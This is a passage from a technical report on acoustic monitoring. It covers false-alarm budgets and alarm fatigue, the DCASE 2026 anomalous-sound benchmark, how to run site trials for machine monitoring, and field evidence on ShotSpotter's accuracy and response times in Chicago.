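| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 910 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 91,000 |

The last column assumes that only one sensor can pick up the fault. In both 100-sensor cases, the system raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

False alarms can also far outnumber true ones in public health screening. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculated that a test with a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce 1,390 false positives a year, compared with an expected 3.7 true positives.

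In practice, false alarms are spread less evenly than in this calculation. A floor-cleaning machine that falsely triggers the detector for ten minutes produces 60 flagged windows, which most software would merge into one alarm. A site should therefore count alarms after merging, using several weeks of its own audio.

### How staff respond to frequent false alarms

Designers of safety alarms often set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and explains that the many false alarms it causes make operators trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often.

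Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, surveyed 65 officers on 15 ships and analysed engine-room alarm logs from 11 of them. Cruise ships averaged roughly 1,600 to 2,600 alarms a day. When asked about their ten most typical alarms, officers said only 29% required them to act. A survey of control-room operators in the late 1990s had found 26%, so the share had changed little despite decades of better displays. Crews silenced many alarms without acknowledging them, and on these systems a silenced alarm does not sound again when the problem returns.

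Hospital staff behave similarly. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a study in a children's hospital where fewer than 1% of bedside alarms needed action and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. An intensive-care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because somebody had silenced that alarm.

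The industrial example most similar to the compressor hall is an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and investigators found that they routinely ignored them. The site with 100 sensors would produce more than twice as many alarms from its microphones alone.

Some experiments did not find that people respond less as false alarms increase. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warning sounds in both its high- and low-reliability conditions, and it cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same as false alarms increased. So the false alarm rate alone is not enough to predict a control room's response rate. The ship and hospital studies are largely observational, and busy staff may respond slowly for other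 reasons. But those studies are closer to monitoring work than a short driving test is, because the alarms continued for months and the staff had other things to do.

A lower threshold detects more real events, but staff may respond to fewer of them if frequent false alarms lead them to check fewer alerts. Suppose a detector has 95% recall but so many false alarms that staff check only a third of its alerts. They would respond to about 32% of real events. If a stricter threshold cut recall to 67% but staff then checked nine alerts in ten, they would respond to about 60%. These response rates are invented, but a site can measure its own by staging events without telling the staff on shift.

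### Working back from the alarms a team can answer

It is safer to start with the operator's workload and calculate the false positive rate from it. The two main references in the process industries are IEC 62682, an international standard with formal requirements, and EEMUA 191, non-mandatory guidance from an association of industrial equipment users (ABB, *Alarm Management*, 2021). Both suggest an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation, or 144 a day.

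IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. The guide rates an average of more than two alarms per ten minutes as poor. Because averages can hide bursts, it also sets a target of no more than ten alarms in any ten-minute period. Microphones are prone to bursts, since one clap of thunder can trigger dozens of them. These figures come from earlier editions of the IEC and EEMUA references. IEC published a new edition in 2022 and EEMUA in 2024, so a site should check the current text.

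The targets suit large plants with a permanently staffed control room, and the guide advises other sites to adjust them. A guard who has to walk to each location needs a lower limit on alarms, while a city reviewer who listens to a short clip can handle more. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds a test that applies at any site: every alarm should have a defined response, and staff should have time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

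The 144 alarms also have to cover everything on the operator's screen, including pressures, temperatures and failed pumps. The IChemE guide rates a system as poor if its ten most frequent alarms make up more than 5% of the total. Giving 5% to the sound detector is therefore generous, and it comes to 7.2 alarms a day. If nearly all of them are false, the permitted false positive rate is:

f = false alarms allowed per day / (8,640 × number of sensors)

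For 100 sensors that is 7.2 / 864,000, or 1 in 120,000.

The remaining recall must then be read from the detector's ROC curve, preferably measured on recordings from the site. The table below uses an invented curve for 100 sensors on 100 machines, which together have one real fault a day. It assumes that the scores of normal and faulty windows follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 95% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Such a detector would have an AUC of about 99.96%.

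| False alarms allowed | Permitted false positive rate | Recall that remains | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 864 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1 in 910 |
| 144 a day (one operator's whole budget) | 1 in 6,000 | 87% | 1 in 166 |
| 7.2 a day (5% of that budget) | 1 in 120,000 | 67% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 a week | 1 in 6 million | 36% | 7 in 10 |

A detector with a nearly perfect AUC can therefore miss a third of the faults at a workable alarm rate. The real curve could be better or worse, because the result depends on the far tail of the normal scores, and a short test contains very little of that tail.

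The compressor hall has an even stricter limit on false alarms. If it has eight detectors and uses ten-second windows, one false evacuation a quarter allows one false positive in about 6.3 million windows, which is close to the last row. At that threshold, this detector would find 36% of leaks in a single window, but the requirement is 95%. The hall needs a much better detector, or a decision rule that uses how long a leak lasts.

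A system that detects several sounds also has to divide its allowed alarms among them. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated this problem with nine symptoms. When each symptom could trigger an alarm before 10% of treatments, at least one alarm preceded 35.7% of treatments. The researchers then compared two ways to cap the total at 10%. Dividing the alarms equally gave each symptom an alarm rate of about 1.1%. Using a single risk threshold for all nine produced no alarms for anxiety and nausea, which were the least likely to get worse. Similarly, a city that used one probability threshold for fireworks, breaking glass and gunfire could get no alarms for the rarest of these sounds, which may be the one it most needs to detect.

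### Reducing false alarms, and what it costs

Longer windows reduce false alarms because the detector makes fewer decisions. One-minute windows give 1,440 decisions a day instead of 8,640, so at the same false positive rate the single sensor's daily false alarms fall from 8.6 to 1.4. However, the result may arrive up to a minute after the sound, and short sounds become harder to detect. For a detector that averages its score over the window, as the autoencoder described earlier does, a 200 ms impact makes up 2% of a ten-second window but only 0.3% of a one-minute window. Longer windows are therefore suitable for detecting a worn bearing but not a gunshot.

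Another option is to require two detections in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% would become one in a million, and the single sensor would raise a false alarm about once in 116 days. Recall would fall from 95% to 90%. As with paired sensors, though, the errors are not independent, because noise that causes a false detection in one window often continues into the next. If half of all false detections repeat in the next window, about four false alarms a day remain. Two ten-second windows also exceed the hall's 15-second limit, so the hall would need shorter windows. A sound that ends within one window would never raise an alarm.

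How much a delay reduces false alarms depends on how long they last. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have removed most of them, including any that signaled short but real emergencies. A plant can plot the alarm durations in its own log before choosing a delay.

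Ebbers, Haeb-Umbach and Serizel (2023), in *Post-Processing Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Systems*, smoothed detector output with 40 median filter lengths, from no filtering to five seconds. Longer filters tended to work better at low false alarm rates because they delete brief false detections, while shorter filters worked better for high recall. A default filter tuned for the average score is therefore often too short for an alarm system. But a one-second filter would delete the 200 ms glass break from the shop recording, so each type of sound needs its own filter length.

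Thresholds can also vary by site. The operator records ordinary sound for a month, scores it, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted number of windows exceed it. One sensor yields 259,200 ten-second windows in 30 days. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 1 in 120,000 windows, only about two may exceed the threshold, so a couple of unusual noises determine the threshold. Confirming the rate with 95% confidence would take about 360,000 event-free windows without a false alarm, or 42 days from one sensor. Normal sound can't be used to measure recall, which still requires staged or recorded events.

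Someone has to maintain these settings. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites one study in which alarm fatigue fell after training that included individual alarm settings, and another which found that nurses often kept the default settings.

Calibration adjusts the scores so they can be read as probabilities, which means that 80% of the windows that score 0.8 should contain the event. It usually leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it does not improve the trade-off between recall and false alarms. However, it lets a site set the threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against that of a needless check. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, an alarm is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%, provided that staff check every alarm.

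The calibration has to use the site's base rate. In a test set where half the windows contain faults, a calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a fault. For the machine with one fault in 864,000 windows, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 864,000, a probability of about 0.01%, so a screen showing "99% confident" would badly mislead the operator. Calibration also needs examples of real events, which are scarce for faults and leaks.

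Sometimes the best way to reduce frequent alarms is to repair whatever sets them off. On one cruise ship, Schliemann-Haug and colleagues worked with the crew for seven days and fixed the causes of six of the ten most frequent alarms, which had made up about 21% of the ship's alarms over the previous six months. Some of the ten had simple causes, such as a tank that needed topping up. Two came from valves fitted the wrong way, which made the controllers work in reverse. Changing the alarm limits would have reduced these alarms without correcting the valves.

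## Testing machine monitoring under noise and changed conditions

An alarm threshold works only while normal sound stays close to what it was when the threshold was set. In a factory, normal sound can change from hour to hour. *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (Saengthong and Shinozaki, 2026) describes how louder background noise can push a healthy machine's anomaly score above the threshold, causing false alarms until someone retunes the system.

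Even without background noise, a change of speed, load or product can alter a healthy machine's sound more than a fault would. Faults are also too rare and varied to collect in advance, so engineers cannot tune the detector for a new machine by checking which settings catch its faults.

Neighbouring machines can also drown out the target. In one ironmaking building, discussed below, 13 vibrating screens share a space. If they were all equally loud at a microphone, the other 12 together would be about 11 decibels louder than the one under test.

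### How the DCASE benchmark works

The largest public test of these problems is Task 2 of the 2026 DCASE challenge, which also supplied the autoencoder baseline described earlier. For each machine type, Nishida and colleagues gave entrants 990 clips of normal sound from the usual operating condition and only 10 from a changed one, such as a different speed or product model. Each clip lasts about ten seconds, so entrants had nearly three hours of sound from the usual condition and less than two minutes from the changed one.

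Entrants developed their systems on seven machine types, with labelled test clips to check their work. The final test used five other types: a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a dust-collector blower. Entrants received normal training clips for these five but no labelled faults, so they couldn't tune their systems to the new machines. The 200 test clips for each machine had no labels for the operating condition, and a system had to use one threshold for both conditions.

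In 2026, the organisers added a second microphone. One microphone stood near the machine and the other farther away, while loudspeakers in the four corners of a laboratory replayed noise recorded in factories and suburbs. The organisers simulated this arrangement by computer for some of the development machines.

The official score is the harmonic mean, across all machines, of three figures: the AUC under the usual condition, the AUC under the changed condition, and the partial AUC at false positive rates up to 10%. Guessing gives about 50% on each. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to low values, so poor results on one machine pull the score down.

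### The results and the far microphone

DCASE (2026) ranked 175 systems, counting two versions of the baseline. The winner, from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), scored 70.24, and the next best team scored 65.46. The simple autoencoder baseline scored 59.80, and only 67 systems beat it. The winner therefore beat guessing by about twice as much as the baseline did, but it was still far from reliable detection. Its AUC ranged from 68% on the toothbrush to 89% on the blower.

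The far microphone helps because sound from a nearby source weakens quickly with distance. If one microphone is 5 cm from the machine and the other is 50 cm away, the machine is up to 20 decibels quieter at the far one. Noise from the corners of the room is about equally loud at both, so a sound that is much louder at the near microphone probably comes from the machine.

In *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compare the two recordings, because echoes and arrival times differ between the two positions and simple subtraction would not isolate the machine. They passed both recordings through BEATs, a pretrained audio encoder. After each of the encoder's main layers, they inserted a small new layer that uses the far recording's features to correct those of the near recording.

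They trained the new layers on simulated rooms in which they knew the clean sound. Each room had a near microphone, a far microphone and noise from four corners, sometimes 10 decibels louder than the target. Training adjusted the new layers until the features from the two noisy recordings matched the original encoder's features for the clean sound. They then fine-tuned the network on the challenge's normal machine sounds.

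The finished system compares a new clip with the normal training clips, one frequency band at a time, and averages the distances to the closest matches. If the new clip combines a machine sound and a noise that appear only separately in the training clips, each band may still have a close match. The system gives extra weight to moments that differ from the rest of the clip, so that averaging doesn't hide a single knock. Finally, it rescales the scores to account for having few clips from the changed condition.

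Most of the benefit from the far microphone came from one machine. Adding it to BEATs raised the overall score on the seven development machines from 60.3 to 63.2. The valve's score rose from 66.6 to 93.3, but no other machine gained more than 2.2 points, and the scores for the bearing and one toy car fell slightly. The valve was also one of the machines whose two-microphone recordings were simulated. A plant should therefore try a second microphone on a few of its own machines before installing one everywhere.

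Development results also poorly predicted which of MERL's four entries would win. The entry with the highest development score, 66.2, combined two networks and scored 66.0 on the new machines. The winner used a single type of network and had scored only 64.6 in development.

### From scores to yes/no decisions

A plant cannot tell from a score near 70 how many alarms to expect. Entrants also had to label every test clip normal or faulty, and DCASE published the resulting recall and precision but did not count these labels in the ranking. DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026) explains that counting them might encourage entrants to tune thresholds to the test clips, which the rules forbid. Some teams may therefore have put little effort into their thresholds, but a plant needs a threshold to run an alarm.

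Fourteen systems from six teams flagged every clip as faulty on all five machines. Their recall was 100% and their precision 50%, which shows that half the test clips were faulty. One of these systems still ranked 29th, because the official score depends only on how a system orders the clips. Another team's four systems missed nearly every faulty clip, with a recall of 0% on three machines and about 3% on the other two.

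With equal numbers of normal and faulty clips, recall R and precision P give the false positive rate f:

f = R × (1 − P) / P

The table shows the result of applying this to the winner. It also shows how many flags would be real if one clip in 1,000 were faulty, based on that result and the base-rate formula from the threshold calculations.

| Machine | Recall | Precision | Estimated false positive rate | Real flags at 1 fault in 1,000 clips |
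|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy drone | 47% | 73% | 17% | 1 in 370 |
| Toothbrush | 72% | 59% | 49% | 1 in 680 |
| Sewing machine | 52% | 71% | 21% | 1 in 400 |
| Sander | 46% | 71% | 19% | 1 in 400 |
| Blower | 100% | 61% | 65% | 1 in 650 |

The estimated rates are approximate because the published recall and precision appear to be harmonic means of the results under the two conditions. For example, several systems have a recall of 98.99%, which is the harmonic mean of 98% and 100%. With this averaging, a system that missed every fault in only one condition could have a published recall of 0%.

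These rates are rough estimates, but they are far too high for an alarm. A detector that checked a ten-second clip every ten seconds would wrongly flag the healthy blower about 5,600 times a day and the healthy sander about 1,600 times. F1 would be misleading here too, because flagging every clip gives an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than the winner's on every machine except the blower.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags, and the partial AUC indicates roughly how much recall would remain. Assuming the usual rescaling, which sets guessing at 50%, the winner's partial AUC corresponds to an average recall of 19% on the sander and 54% on the blower across false positive rates from 0 to 10%, compared with 5% for guessing. A false positive rate of 5%, the middle of that range, would still produce 432 false flags a day from one microphone.

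The baseline's threshold also carried over poorly to new recordings. Its designers fitted a curve to the anomaly scores of normal sound and set the threshold to flag the top 10%. By the same estimate as above, it flagged about 50% of the drone's normal test clips, 77% of the sander's and all of the toothbrush's. One likely reason is that an autoencoder reconstructs the clips it trained on better than new clips from the same healthy machine. A plant should set its threshold on normal recordings that were not used in training.

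### What changed conditions do to the scores

The baseline's average AUC on the five test machines was 66.1% under the usual condition and 57.3% under the changed one, but the difference varied widely between machines. The AUC fell from 67% to 44% on the sander and rose from 69% to 88% on the blower.

Another entry, ranked 58th, had an AUC of 78% on the toy drone under the usual condition and 30% under the changed one. Faulty clips scored higher than healthy clips from the changed condition only 30% of the time. The system had largely learned to detect the change in operating conditions, so an alarm based on it would go off mainly when staff changed the settings.

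Correcting for the change can leave a system performing worse under the usual condition than under the changed one. The 71st-ranked entry averaged 57% under the usual condition and 67% under the changed one. Lowering all scores from the changed condition also lowers the scores for faulty machines, which makes them harder to separate from healthy machines recorded in the usual condition. A supplier should report results for each operating condition separately, because an average could hide a failure in either one.

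The challenge also makes the task easier by stating which machine each clip comes from. Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026), in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, withheld that information in tests on five earlier DCASE datasets, whose test sets each had 7 to 21 machines. A system then had to compare each clip with every machine's normal sound and keep the lowest anomaly score. This creates a new way to miss a fault, because a failing fan may sound like a healthy pump.

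An autoencoder lost about 20% of its margin above guessing in these tests. Systems trained to tell machines apart lost only 2 to 3%, which makes them a better choice where one microphone covers several machines that run one at a time. Each recording contained only one of the monitored machines, so the tests did not cover several running at once.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The machines in the final test were small enough for a laboratory, and the organisers damaged machines deliberately to produce the faults. A deliberate fault has a known cause and start time, whereas a natural one may develop over months and be barely audible when it would be cheapest to repair. Replayed factory noise is realistic in content, but loudspeakers in the corners of a quiet room do not reproduce the vibration from a neighbouring machine on the same factory floor.

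The changes in condition are also sudden, such as a switch from one speed to another. The benchmark does not follow a single machine for months while its parts wear, dust collects on the microphone and the weather changes. A system could rank first and still produce more false alarms with each week after installation.

The results are still useful despite these limits, because the challenge tests many methods on the same unfamiliar machines, with test labels hidden from entrants, and few suppliers publish anything comparable. A system that does badly there is unlikely to do better in a louder building with less preparation. A good result justifies only a trial on site.

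### Results from working plants

*On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that studies of acoustic monitoring in physical deployments are still scarce. Its own experiment compares small computers and their microphones by playing them machine sounds derived from the DCASE datasets. This tests the hardware more realistically than feeding audio files to a program, but the sounds still come from recordings.

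The most encouraging recent result comes from the stock house of an operating blast furnace, where vibrating screens prepare raw materials for the furnace. For *Few-Shot Adaptation for Anomalous Sound Detection at Low False-Positive Rate*, Lugani, Pichler and colleagues (2026) recorded there over several months with one microphone about 5 metres from a line of screens. The sound level was around 95 decibels. Real faults were too rare to study, so experienced plant staff recreated typical ones, including broken springs and loose metal plates that knock against the machine.

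The system first learned from normal sound only. The researchers then retrained it to separate normal sound from faults, using one to four minutes of fault recordings from a single machine, and tested it on faults at two other machines. They repeated this with each of the three machines as the source of the fault recordings.

| Share of fault windows detected | Normal sound only | After learning from one machine's faults |
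|---|---|---|
| At a 1% false positive rate | 64% | 89% |
| At a 0.1% false positive rate | 9% | 61% |

This is a success under harsh conditions. The test contained almost 20 hours of normal sound, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. Detection also improved on machines for which the system had no fault recordings. The result suggests that a plant should save the recordings from its first fault, because a few minutes of them may help more than a better model trained only on normal sound.

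The system makes one decision a second, so even a 0.1% false positive rate means about 86 false flags a day. A loose plate keeps knocking until someone fixes it, so the system could wait for three flags within a minute before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, this rule would cut false alarms to about one every three weeks and still catch nearly every such fault. Errors are not independent, so the plant would have to measure the actual false alarm rate.

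The study is also limited by its fault recordings, which total only 400 seconds and contain recreated faults, including distinctive metallic impacts. The partial AUC, measured here up to a 1% false positive rate, ranged from 65% to 79% depending on which machine supplied the examples. Lugani and colleagues plan to test more types of fault and longer deployments.

*From Noise to Knowledge* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to collect and label real faults. It used recordings from a pumped-storage hydropower plant, which pumps water uphill and later releases it to generate electricity. Its dataset from normal operation contains nearly an hour of routine sound and one unusual event, which lasted five seconds as the plant switched from generating to pumping. With only one event, a detector's recall can only be 0% or 100%. Plant staff said that unusual sounds typically occur during start-up, changes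 of mode and load adjustments. Muting the alarm at those times to reduce false alarms could therefore hide the events it is meant to detect.

*Planing It by Ear* (2025) covers a machine that planes boards in a working sawmill. The dataset has about 21 hours of sound in 7,562 clips, and the evaluation clips span two days of operation. An expert labelled some of the anomalies, but others may remain unlabelled. The scoring would count a correct detection of an unlabelled anomaly as a false positive and would not penalise a detector for missing one.

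The mill's training clips were recorded shortly after staff had sharpened the knives or changed the cutting head. This is a sensible way to get clean examples of normal sound, but a model trained on them may treat ordinary wear as a fault. Whether that is an error depends on what the mill's operators want to detect, so they should decide in advance how much wear counts as abnormal.

The trackside bearing detectors described earlier are already in regular service, but their task is easier in one respect because they check one kind of part with a distinctive fault sound. None of the newer studies tracks an anomaly detector's live alarms over months and records what maintenance staff found when they responded. Until such studies exist, a plant has to rely mainly on its own trial.

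### Running a trial on site

The trial should begin with a list of the ways a healthy machine's sound can change. Staff who operate and repair the machines know these better than the supplier does.

| Condition to vary | How to cover it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, load and product | Record every setting in use, including rare ones | A detector may flag the setting instead of a fault |
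| Start-up, shutdown and mode changes | Record several of each | Unusual sounds may cluster here |
| Neighbouring machines | Record with them running, stopped and under repair | Background noise alone can raise the score |
| Wear | Record from one service to the next | Training only on fresh parts can make wear look like a fault |
| Microphone | Fit a replacement unit, and move it half a metre | Staff will eventually replace or knock it |
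| Irregular noise | Include cleaning, deliveries and heavy rain | A short trial can easily miss these |

Next, the plant has to divide the recordings between training and testing. Dividing clips at random makes the test results too good, because clips from the same hour share the same load, weather and background. Overlapping windows make this worse. The stock-house system used 1.37-second windows that started one second apart, so each shared about a quarter of its audio with the next. Lugani and colleagues kept separate sets of normal recordings for training and testing, but a random split of the windows would have put almost the same sound in both.

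All recordings from the same day should go into the same set, either training or test, and the test days should come after the training days, as they will when the system is in use. All recordings of one fault should also stay in the same set. Splitting by day tests whether the system still works on the same machine next month, while holding out a machine tests whether the chosen settings work on one whose faults nobody has used for tuning.

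The operator of the example compressor hall could use both divisions if it monitored the four compressors, A to D, for mechanical faults with a system separate from the leak detectors.

| Recordings | Compressors A, B and C | Compressor D |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 3, normal sound | Train the model | Train the model with the same settings |
| Week 4, normal sound | Set the threshold | Set the threshold by the same rule |
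| Week 4, staged faults | Choose the settings and supply fault examples | None |
| Weeks 5 to 8, normal sound and staged faults | Test on new days | Test on a new machine |

The model may learn D's normal sound, because a plant can always record that before relying on the alarm, but nobody may use D's faults to adjust anything. The team then repeats the analysis with A, B and C each taking D's place, which requires staged faults on all four compressors in both periods. If the model does much worse on one compressor than on the others, the average would overstate its performance on that compressor.

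Maintenance staff should stage the faults, since they know which ones they can create and reverse safely. These may include a loose cover or a misadjusted valve. For faults too dangerous to create, the team can play recordings through a loudspeaker near the machine, but it should report those results separately because a loudspeaker does not reproduce the machine's vibration. The team should test each fault at several loads, with the neighbouring machines both on and off.

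Before week 5, the team fixes the model, the threshold and the rule for merging flags into alarms, and records them. During the test the system only logs its alarms, and existing inspections continue. A technician checks the machine after each alarm, and also at random times without an alarm to find faults the system missed. If anyone changes the threshold after seeing the test results, the test has to start again on new days.

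The report should give recall for each type of fault and operating condition, and the number of merged false alarms for each day and compressor. The worst day matters as much as the average, because staff may lose trust in the system during one bad shift. If the failures all occur at one speed, the plant can set a separate threshold for that speed, as long as the machine's controller can send the current speed to the detector. If they occur on random days, a new threshold is unlikely to help, and the plant should first look for the source of the noise.

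An eight-week test cannot cover both summer and winter, so the plant should repeat at least a week of it in the opposite season before relying on the same threshold all year. It should also repeat at least a week of the test after any major overhaul.

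## What field evidence from gunshot detection shows

Audio surveillance has a long field record, which machine monitoring still lacks. ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection network, was operating in roughly 170 cities by 2024. Chicago used it in 12 of its 22 police districts from 2017 to 2024, and police received more than 70,000 alerts in the last 20 months of that period. Police also kept timed records of calls, dispatches and shootings, so outsiders can compare the alerts with what officers found.

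The argument over whether ShotSpotter "works" mixes three claims that each need separate evidence: that its alerts correspond to gunfire, that police arrive sooner, and that fewer people get shot. For example, even perfectly accurate alerts would not show that the system prevents shootings.

### From a bang to a patrol car

After ShotSpotter's software and a human reviewer have both classified a sound as gunfire, the company alerts a police support centre, which notifies Chicago's emergency dispatchers (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023, *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*). Dispatchers treat the alert as Priority 1, the same as an emergency (911) call about a threat to someone's life. Officers drive to the reported location and search within 25 metres of it for victims, witnesses and evidence.

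Chicago police made about 70 of these trips a day, which doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed an immediate response. A search took about 20 minutes and involved more than three officers on average, for a total of about 75 officer-hours a day.

When officers find an empty street, they can't tell whether the detection process failed or, if it did, at which step. The software and the reviewer may both have mistaken a firework for a shot, the reported position may be wrong, or someone may have fired a gun and left.

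### Why accuracy is hard to establish

Staff who loosen a plate on a vibrating screen know that the fault is real and when it began. A city rarely has this kind of knowledge, called ground truth, about a suspected gunshot, because real shots often leave no evidence. Piza (2024) points out in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* that revolvers don't eject their casings, and that people who were shot at but not hurt may refuse to talk to police.

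If police never find gun evidence after a false alert, the share of alerts they confirm depends on two unknowns:

confirmed share = precision × share of real shootings that leave evidence police find

Suppose police confirm 10% of alerts. The precision could then be almost anything:

| Share of real shootings that leave evidence police find | Precision of the alerts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
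| 25% | 40% |
| 11% | 91% |

The example city allows at most one dispatch in ten to a place without gunfire. A detection system with a 10% confirmation rate would meet that limit only if about eight in nine real shootings left no evidence that police could find.

Recall is just as hard to measure. A shot that neither a sensor nor a caller reports usually leaves no record, so most known missed detections are shootings in which someone was hit.

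SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, has advertised an accuracy of 97% and a false-positive rate of about 0.5% across all its customers from 2019 to 2021. Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody had independently tested these figures. In Chicago, the company has said that it bases its confidence on its monthly performance reports and on what police tell it about missed and misplaced shootings. This method can produce a very high score because an alert counts as correct unless someone complains. Police in Chicago emailed the company about at least 575 missed or misplaced shootings in 2023. With roughly 42,000 alerts a year, that would be an error rate of only 1.4%, but it would exclude alerts where officers searched, found nothing and did not email the company.

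### How many alerts police confirm

Three reviews of police records found that police could confirm few gunshot alerts. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that police found evidence of a gun crime after fewer than 10% of the alerts they responded to. New York City's comptroller found in 2024 that 87% of responses ended with no evidence of a shooting or no way to confirm one. Both figures appear in a 2024 investigation by the newsroom Type Investigations and the newspaper South Side Weekly. The third review was by the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights group that later sued Chicago over the system. It found that 89% of alerts in Chicago led to no report of a gun crime and 86% to no report of any crime, according to the University of Michigan Ford School's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*. The two Chicago reviews cover much the same period, so they are largely the same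 evidence.

The 2023 and 2024 data give a similar result. Chicago police recorded a little over 5,000 outdoor homicides, nonfatal shootings and reckless firearm discharges in the covered districts, and about 78% of them had an alert nearby. If each of those had one alert, about 6% of the 70,000 alerts would match a recorded gun crime.

SoundThinking replied to the inspector general that its alerts are themselves "digital" evidence of gun crimes. That argument is circular when the question is whether the alerts are correct. But critics go too far if they call nine in ten alerts false, because the reviews counted unconfirmed alerts, some of which were certainly real shots.

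Comparing the system with human callers is more informative, because officers who respond to a call about gunfire face the same lack of evidence. Piza and colleagues made this comparison in Kansas City, Missouri, as part of a federally funded study that used more than 15 years of data from there and Chicago. They found that shots-fired incidents in the ShotSpotter area were about 15% more likely to end as "unfounded", meaning that police could not confirm gunfire. If police failed to confirm 60 of every 100 calls, for example, they would fail to confirm about 69 of every 100 incidents in the ShotSpotter area. By this measure, the system is somewhat worse than the public at reporting gunfire that police can verify, though far from useless. Piza considers false alerts a plausible explanation but lacked the data to test it.

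### Fireworks and other bangs

Fireworks, backfiring engines and construction tools can produce a short, loud burst that resembles a gunshot. Over a few hundred metres, echoes from buildings blur the details that would distinguish these sounds from gunfire. Reviewers hear the same blurred recording that the software classified, so they may make the same mistake.

The number of false alerts also depends on how many other bangs there are. Suppose the software and reviewer together pass 90% of gunshots and 1% of fireworks, and that there are 20 gunshots in a night:

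| | Ordinary night | Holiday night |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 100 | 5,000 |
| Real alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | 1 | 50 |
| Precision | 95% | 26% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a system can perform well in a winter trial and badly in early July without any change in its error rates. Reviewers could reject more doubtful sounds on holiday nights, but they would then reject more gunshots too. A supplier should therefore report results separately for the nights around major holidays.

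### Missed shootings

SoundThinking and the Chicago police repeatedly claimed that the sensors detected more than 97% of gunfire. The company's contract set a lower standard of at least 90% for outdoor gunfire above .25 calibre fired without a silencer. To check the detection rate, reporters for Type Investigations and South Side Weekly looked for an alert within half a mile and one hour of every outdoor shooting and reckless discharge that police had recorded in the covered districts from January 2023 to August 2024.

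The reporters found an alert for about 78% of the incidents. The monthly rate never reached 90%, ranging from about 70% in July 2023 to nearly 86% in February 2023. The missed incidents included at least 180 homicides and more than 600 nonfatal shootings. Stricter screening of fireworks might explain some of the summer drop, but SoundThinking did not answer the reporters' questions about it.

The 78% is probably too high. It counts alerts up to half a mile (about 800 metres) away, but the company promised a position within 25 metres and an alert in under 60 seconds, so some of the matches would not have met the contract. Some matches will also be coincidences. If alerts were spread evenly over the covered area and the day, about one missed shooting in 20 would have an unrelated alert close enough to count as a match.

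The figure for shootings that hit someone is lower, at 70%, and is the better estimate of recall. Police may have learned of some reckless discharges only because of an alert, so the system could not have missed those. They usually learn of gunshot victims in other ways, such as through a hospital. The police department's own spreadsheet showed a higher miss rate, with no alert for 41% of shootings that hit someone. It listed every such shooting, so it may include indoor ones, which the system is not designed to detect.

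SoundThinking called the data selective and misleading. It also pointed out that Chicago police had never found it in breach of contract, even though the city had a financial incentive to do so. That point about the contract is fair, but it does not explain the missing alerts. The reporters could not tell which shooters had used silencers or small-calibre guns, but neither is common enough in Chicago to explain a gap this large.

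A company executive admitted in internal emails that the network had missed a 2022 shooting, in which 55 rounds were fired and two men were wounded, because nearby sensors were not working properly. The example sites guard against such unnoticed failures by requiring prompt reports of broken sensors.

A city that wants better figures has to create its own ground truth. Without warning the reviewers, police can fire guns into bullet traps at surveyed points to measure recall and set off fireworks to measure false alerts. Hospital records list shooting victims independently of the sensors. Investigators can also look for camera footage of a random sample of ordinary alerts. Routine police records can help as well. WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024) describes a council order that called on police to publish how many alerts had no matching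 911 call and how many led to casings, weapons or arrests.

### Speed and position

The evidence is much more favorable to ShotSpotter on speed. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, an earlier article by Piza, reports that when an alert and a 911 call in Kansas City concerned the same incident, the alert came a median of 93 seconds before the first call. That saved nearly 12% of the total time police and ambulances took to respond and get the victim to hospital. The Chicago data did not allow the same comparison.

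Most results from other cities support the same conclusion. The list below comes from SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, so the company chose the studies.

| City | Result with ShotSpotter |
|---|---|
| Durham, North Carolina | Median police response 1.2 minutes faster |
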